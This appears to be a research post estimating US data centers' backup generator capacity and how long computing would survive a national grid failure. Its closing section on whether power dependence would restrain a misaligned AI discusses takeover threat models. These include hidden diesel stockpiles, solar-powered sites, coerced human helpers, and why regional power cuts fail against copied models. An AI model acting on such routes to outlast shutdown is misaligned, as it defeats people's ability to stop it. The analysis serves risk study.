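Meta's Prometheus site combines ordinary buildings, rented halls and weatherproof tents. In July 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* reported that the tent design had no backup generation because Meta wanted the chips running quickly. The tents have since gained some protection. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) notes batteries near a new gas plant beside the southern tents. Infrared drone video from August showed heat from four of the six tents there and about 139 MW of turbines running. Three small diesel generators were running at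 the northern tents, far too few to power the chips.

A data center that runs on its own gas turbines depends on a pipeline instead of the grid. By mid-2026 four American data center projects had about 2 GW of such power running, and 59 planned about 90 GW, according to Thomas. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 GW of binding equipment orders. The turbines can keep running through a grid failure if the site can operate disconnected from the grid, but a long blackout may cut off their gas, since some wells, processing plants and compressors use grid power. Some sites therefore keep a second power source. At xAI's first Memphis site, some turbines stayed as backup after the grid connection arrived, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. electricity grid stretches thin*, and the Vantage site in Sterling has diesel generators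 to back up its gas turbines. If the grid failed at Abilene, the turbines could power only about two of the buildings, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building.

Amazon justifies its generators by pointing to the "critical services" that customers rely on, although Anthropic uses the AI chips at New Carlisle. A company that can later rent the same buildings to hospitals or banks has a reason to build them all to one standard. Regulation is another reason to install backup power. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator disconnect loads above 75 MW when the grid is under stress. According to Inside Climate News' *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace*, a BloombergNEF analyst said that some business leaders were considering 50 to 100 hours of on-site backup in response to changing Texas rules. The cost calculation for Atlanta would be much less favorable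 in a place where the grid operator may switch the site off.

Backup generators may not last as long at AI data centers as they do elsewhere. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that rapid power swings are making batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out much sooner than expected. The engine failure rates used earlier came from machines that didn't carry this kind of load, so they may be too low for AI sites.

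### How much backup exists in total

American data centers had an estimated 55 GW of diesel generators in 2024, up from 20 GW in 2018, according to *Diesel Generators at Data Centers*, a report by the Better Data Center Project, which works to limit data centers' environmental harm. Latitude Media repeated the estimate without saying that it covers only the United States.

US data centers used about 200 million MWh in 2024, an average of 23 GW. Their diesel capacity was about 2.4 times that, almost the same ratio as in 2018. Spare engines, peaks above the average and partly filled server halls all contribute to the margin. The ratio would fall if many operators copied Fairwater Atlanta, but the 2024 figure would not show this because most large AI sites opened later.

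The national figure is uncertain. The Department of Energy's January 2026 count was much lower, at more than 35 GW, even though it included industrial sites. Neither figure is broken down by type of data center, so the share of the generators at AI sites is unknown. The diesel estimate also omits other fuels. According to *Diesel Generators*, a textbook chapter, diesel accounted for just over 74 percent of the backup generators that data centers deployed in 2024.

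Virginia had issued permits for over 10,500 generators at data centers by the end of 2025, with a total capacity of 27 GW, or about 2.6 MW each. Some of these generators may not be installed yet. Northern Virginia's data centers drew only 4.1 GW in 2024, so the permits must cover a lot of planned growth. Virginia's share of the nation's generators can't be calculated by dividing its 27 GW by the national 55 GW, because the 27 GW counts permits at the end of 2025 and the 55 GW is an estimate of capacity a year earlier. Oregon's 6 GW is an even looser measure of installed capacity because it includes generators that operators have only proposed.

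## How long computing would last if the grid and fuel deliveries stopped

If the whole US grid failed and no more fuel arrived, about three-quarters of the country's data center computing would probably still be running after a day, about a fifth after two days and almost none after four. Several inputs to this estimate are assumptions, and more pessimistic or optimistic assumptions put the two-day figure anywhere from 4 to 76 percent. No blackout has covered the whole country, so the evidence comes from single sites and smaller blackouts.

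### Sorting the country's data centers

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers used 192 million MWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity, and forecasts 464 million MWh for 2028. At a constant growth rate, they would use about 298 million MWh in 2026, an average load of 34 GW.

S&P Global (2026) gives a much higher figure, 64.4 GW of grid power supplied to data centers in 2025. That figure includes cryptocurrency mining, which Smith and colleagues leave out, and is probably closer to peak demand than to average use. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use only about half the capacity of their grid connections, so an average load of 34 GW would correspond to about 68 GW of connections.

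The table groups the 34 GW by how long each site could run. The low case combines every unfavorable assumption and the high case every favorable one, so the actual figures are unlikely to match either case.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generators for the computing | 15% | 5% | 2% |
| About 12 hours of fuel (8 to 16) | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 24 to 48 hours | 45% | 55% | 55% |
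| 72 to 96 hours | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Own gas supply | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Load, as a share of design load | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| How full the tanks are | 75% | 85% | 100% |
| Sites where a shared fault stops every generator | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Single engine failures that stop computing | All | Half | None |
| Pipeline gas | Stops at once | Fades after a day | Lasts the week |

The low estimate, that 2 percent of computing has no generators, counts only Fairwater Atlanta, which has a facility load of about 760 MW. Epoch AI put all US AI data centers at around 5 GW and projected 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, so they may draw about 11 GW now. The high estimate assumes that nearly half of that load has no generators for its chips, which would be 15 percent of the national data center load. The central estimate of 5 percent is a guess between the two.

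No survey shows what share of the other sites holds each amount of fuel, so those shares are assumptions too. Most published figures for single sites are between 24 and 96 hours, and the new giant campuses whose permits list their tanks hold about 30 hours of fuel, so the 24-to-48-hour group is the largest. The 12-hour group represents operators who store only the Uptime Institute's minimum. Running times are assumed to be spread evenly within each group.

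The gas share has a firmer basis. Data centers had about 2 GW of their own gas-fired power running in mid-2026, or 6 percent of the load, and turbines seldom run at full output. The low case counts pipeline gas as a fuel delivery and stops it at once. But some pipeline compressors burn the gas they move, so gas might keep flowing for a while. The central case assumes that all the gas-fired sites run for a day, half of them for two days and none for four. Some may also have backup diesel, as Newkirk and colleagues assume for the off-grid gas plants they model.

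The hours in the table are for full tanks at design load. In the central case, running at three-quarters load makes the fuel last 32 percent longer. But the tanks start 85 percent full and a tenth of their volume is unusable, which cuts the time by a quarter. These effects nearly cancel, so the central case uses the hours in the table. The low case uses 65 percent of those hours, and the high case uses 155 percent.

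The central case uses the earlier survival formula for engines but counts only half of the engine failures, because many sites have spares. It adds 2 percent for shared faults, slightly above the rate in the Iberian record, which has one to three known failures at large data centers out of 197 sites of all sizes.

### The estimate and its variants

In the central estimate, 77 percent of normal national computing would still be running after 24 hours. Sites with 24 to 48 hours of fuel, sites with 72 to 96 hours and gas sites could still run at that point, and together they carry 80 percent of the load. A single engine has a 96.4 percent chance of still running, so counting half of the failures as lost computing removes 1.8 percent of that load, and shared faults remove another 2 percent. The same steps give the rest of the table, which shows computing as a share of the normal national total.

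| Time since grid failure | Deliveries continue | No deliveries, low | No deliveries, central | No deliveries, high | No deliveries, most servers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 75% | 92% | 97% | 27% |
| 12 hours | 92% | 46% | 85% | 97% | 27% |
| 1 day | 91% | 24% | 77% | 92% | 26% |
| 2 days | 90% | 4% | 21% | 76% | 20% |
| 4 days | 89% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 10% |
| 7 days | 86% | 0% | 0% | 8% | 5% |

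In the central case without deliveries, half of the computing stops within about 36 hours. The estimates of zero after four days are approximate, since a few sites hold far more fuel than the estimates include. Netrality's building in Houston, for example, had enough for 7 to 10 days.

If deliveries continue, computing is lost only at sites without generators and where engines fail. This assumes that trucks replace fuel as fast as every diesel site burns it, which would take about 7,000 tanker loads a day across the country. At six loads a day each, about 1,200 trucks would have to deliver only to data centers. It also assumes that deliveries start within the first hours. In Spain, ordinary deliveries seem to have largely stopped on the first afternoon. If American trucks needed a day to start delivering, the first day would look like the central case, which has no deliveries, and the sites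 with the smallest tanks would shut down and restart later.

In the last variant, every diesel site shuts down three-quarters of its servers as soon as its generators have taken over. The fuel then lasts at least 2.3 times as long if all the engines keep running, and about 3.2 times as long if the site can stop the engines it doesn't need. The table uses a factor of 2.5. The servers have to be off because idle ones still draw power. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20 percent of its rated power, so idling three-quarters of the machines in a fully loaded hall would cut the IT load to 40 percent, compared with 25 percent if they were off.

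Switching servers off early produces less computing until about the second day and more after that. Not counting engine failures, the stored diesel would support a total of about 38 hours of the country's normal computing if every site ran at full capacity, and about 24 hours if every site cut back. After seven days, sites with about 18 percent of the country's capacity would still have power, each running a quarter of its servers.

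### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time, with the others at their central values, gives these results without deliveries:

| Change | After 1 day | After 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| None (central case) | 77% | 21% |
| Half load and full tanks | 78% | 59% |
| Full load and tanks 75% full | 48% | 20% |
| 15% of computing has no generators | 67% | 21% |
| Pipelines shut at once | 72% | 19% |
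| Every engine failure counts, and 5% shared faults | 73% | 20% |

The load and the state of the tanks matter most by a wide margin, and engine failures matter little.

The central case may be too cautious about load, but it is hard to tell. American data centers had about two and a half times as much diesel capacity as average load in 2024, which suggests that many engines would run near half load and their tanks would last well beyond the design hours. But the hours that operators report during outages already reflect the day's load and fuel, and they were about 45 at M247's site in Barcelona and at least 48 among the Texas operators. Those figures fit the upper half of the largest group. The two-day result is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and 30 or 40 percent would not be surprising.

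The Iberian blackout also suggests that the central case is somewhat pessimistic about the first half day. Excluding sites without generators, the central case has about 11 percent of computing offline after 12 hours, or about 20 of the 197 sites if all were the same size. Only a few failures became public, but power had returned to much of Spain within 12 hours, and small sites can fail without being reported.

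AI computing would stop sooner. Epoch AI's estimates of IT load for six operating AI sites compared earlier add up to about 4,280 MW. If the sites' turbines and diesel generators worked as planned, roughly 57 to 66 percent of that load would keep running without the grid, depending on whether the generators at Fairwater Wisconsin power its chips. If the gas supply stopped too, only 24 to 33 percent would keep running. Amazon's New Carlisle campus accounts for 24 percent, and Fairwater Wisconsin would add 9 percent if its generators do power its chips.

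### Enough diesel, in the wrong places

If 90 percent of their load ran on diesel, the country's data centers would burn about 52 million gallons a day, or 1.24 million barrels. EconoTimes' *U.S. Refinery Utilization Rose to 97.8% in Week Ended Nov. 27* (2026) gives the latest federal figures, which show that American customers of all kinds used an average of 3.8 million barrels a day of distillate (diesel and heating oil) in the four weeks to 27 November 2026. The data centers would increase that use by about a third.

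Stocks were 106.8 million barrels on the same date, according to US Energy Information Administration (EIA) data reported in EconoTimes' *US commercial crude stocks rise 3.3 million barrels in week* (2026). That would supply the data centers alone for 86 days. If everyone else kept buying at the normal rate and refineries made nothing, the stocks would last 21 days. The tanks at the data centers hold about 2.2 million barrels of usable diesel in the central case, or 2 percent of the national stock.

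Refineries were making 5.5 million barrels of distillate a day in late November, and most of the surplus over domestic use is exported. As long as refineries run, keeping that surplus in the country would more than meet the extra demand from data centers.

But the market has little spare supply to meet a sudden jump in demand. In the week to 23 October, demand rose by 475,000 barrels a day and stocks fell by 1.5 million barrels, according to Reuters' *US crude and distillate inventories fall, gasoline stocks rise, EIA says* (2026). Data centers running on generators would raise demand by more than two and a half times as much. EIA's *Weekly Petroleum Status Report* (2026) put August stocks about 13 percent below the five-year average, and in late November they were still 8 percent below.

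In a national blackout, data centers couldn't get most of the 106.8 million barrels. Some of that fuel fills pipelines, which have to stay full to work, and some sits at refineries and terminals hundreds of miles from the nearest large data center. Terminals without backup power can't load trucks. Some of the stock is heating oil, which people would need in a winter blackout. Data centers would also be competing with hospitals, water utilities and food haulers for the few loads that could be delivered.

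### What stops useful computing sooner

Many of the sites that the estimate counts as running would stop being useful earlier.

Data centers that still have fuel most often become unreachable because their outside network links fail. When the grid failed in Spain and Portugal, mobile data lasted about two hours, far less than most data centers' fuel would. Internet exchanges, where networks connect to each other, are also concentrated in shared buildings. Shreedhar and colleagues found that 255 of the 552 European buildings they mapped host more than one exchange, and that these 255 hold 79 percent of all exchange sites. If one of these buildings runs out of fuel, it can therefore disconnect several exchanges.

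Water may run out before fuel at sites that cool by evaporation. According to Epoch AI, US data centers directly used about 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, or 48 million gallons a day. That is nearly the same volume as the diesel they would burn in a day. If the water utility's pumps have stopped, a site with 48 hours of fuel and 24 hours of stored water can run at full load for only 24 hours.

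Sites also depend on one another. A cloud service may keep its login system in one building, its data in a second and its application in a third. If each building has a 77 percent chance of running after a day and the chances are independent, there is only a 46 percent chance that all three are running. A service that keeps full copies in three places and needs only one of them has a 99 percent chance of running after a day and about a 50 percent chance after two. In practice the chances aren't independent, because neighboring sites share a grid. When Shreedhar and colleagues simulated a failure across four metropolitan areas, between 7 and 40 percent of the addresses they monitored in each area first moved to another of the four, which was also down.

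### Whether dependence on power would restrain an AI

Some people argue that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people who built it, would not kill everyone because it would lose its electricity supply. AI Impacts, a research group, made this argument in reply to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had imagined a conflict with a powerful AI in which "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts thinks the AI would then be doomed too, because people run the power stations and make their spare parts. AI chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes a chain of specialized companies whose engineers learn much of their work by apprenticeship. An AI could try to learn all this itself, but it would have to practice to be sure it could do the work, and people would notice a machine practicing chip manufacturing much more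 easily than they would notice it lying.

Electricity would fail first. A chip lasts at least 1,800 days, while half of US computing would be dark about 36 hours after the grid failed. If everyone had died, nobody could repair an engine, start one by hand or drive a truck, so the outcome would be closer to the low case. The grid would run unattended for some hours or days before failing. Even counting that time, an AI that depended on ordinary data centers and had made no preparations would lose nearly all its computing within a week or two.

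An AI could prepare, however, and it might not need much computing. Epoch AI puts the power draw of a rack of 72 AI chips at just over 100 kW, and cooling would bring that to roughly 120 kW. Running the rack for a year takes about 75,000 gallons of diesel, or ten tanker loads, which a company could buy without attracting attention. A 10 MW site would need about 830 loads a year. The fuel left in the country's terminals after a catastrophe would be enough, by volume, to run that site for 700 years, although untreated diesel keeps for only about two years.

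A fuel stockpile can't supply labor. An engine that ran for a year would need dozens of oil changes and several repairs, which people or robots would have to do. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a full replacement for people as many autonomous robots and secret data centers, growing to a size comparable with the world economy. Its author concedes that hiding all this could be difficult. A hidden fuel store is therefore plausible, but it would only keep the computers running for longer, and the robots needed to make use of that time are much harder to hide.

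A commenter on AI Impacts' essay objected that it misses obvious partial solutions because it never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side. Companies might provide one such solution without any AI planning it, by building data centers that run entirely on solar panels and batteries to avoid the queue for a grid connection. These sites would need repairs but no fuel deliveries. Newkirk and colleagues modeled AI data centers of this kind and found them the cheapest option in 85 percent of US locations once they counted the value of opening earlier (55 percent if gas plants could open faster than expected). The panels would last 25 years, and the batteries would need replacing once, after 13 years.

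Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon machines could do the repairs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they debate when an AI population could maintain itself and grow if every person died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) she calls it plausible in five to ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good enough software, while Lee points to their weak hands, high repair costs and know-how that nobody has written down.

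Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and wants someone to track the number as it falls. If it fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could keep an AI running. Supplying electricity to a small data center already takes few people. A 10 MW site needs two or three tanker loads of fuel a day, so a few drivers, a mechanic and a working fuel terminal could keep it powered for months.

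An AI also doesn't have to kill anyone to take control. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no more capable than people could come to outnumber them and control more resources. If people kept running the power stations under an AI's control, the dependence argument would not apply. Lee thinks a society in which an AI directs workers through earpieces could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace those workers, though he hopes people would refuse.

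In a second version of the argument, people cut the power deliberately to stop an AI. A general blackout would be a poor way to do this, because most homes have no backup and would lose power at once, while 92 percent of the computing would still be running an hour later. Cutting off individual sites would do much less harm, but staff would also have to stop the backup generators. Even then, the disruption could deter the people in charge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that where hospitals, banks or logistics rely on an AI system, an organization may have the legal right and physical access to switch it off but be unable to do without it. It recommends keeping fallback systems and human expertise, and rehearsing the changeover.

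Cutting power to one region would do even less to stop an AI, because copies of a trained model can run wherever there are suitable chips. The continental United States has three largely separate grids, and the Iberian blackout barely crossed into France. If a region with a third of the country's computing shut down, an AI with copies elsewhere would lose a third of its American capacity and nothing abroad. To stop it through the power supply, people would have to cut power to every region where it had a copy and keep it off in all of them until the backup generators ran out of fuel.

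Two theoretical papers treat AI's dependence on people as a temporary source of bargaining power for people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI that relies on people for its upkeep. In the model, such AI can evolve to treat people well, but only if people direct their resources to the systems that do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that an AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as its need for them ends. It also finds that laws protecting people hold only while that need, together with the cost of a conflict, outweighs the share of resources people require. By that reasoning, a data center with its own solar plant slightly weakens people's bargaining position, even if its builders added the plant only to open sooner.
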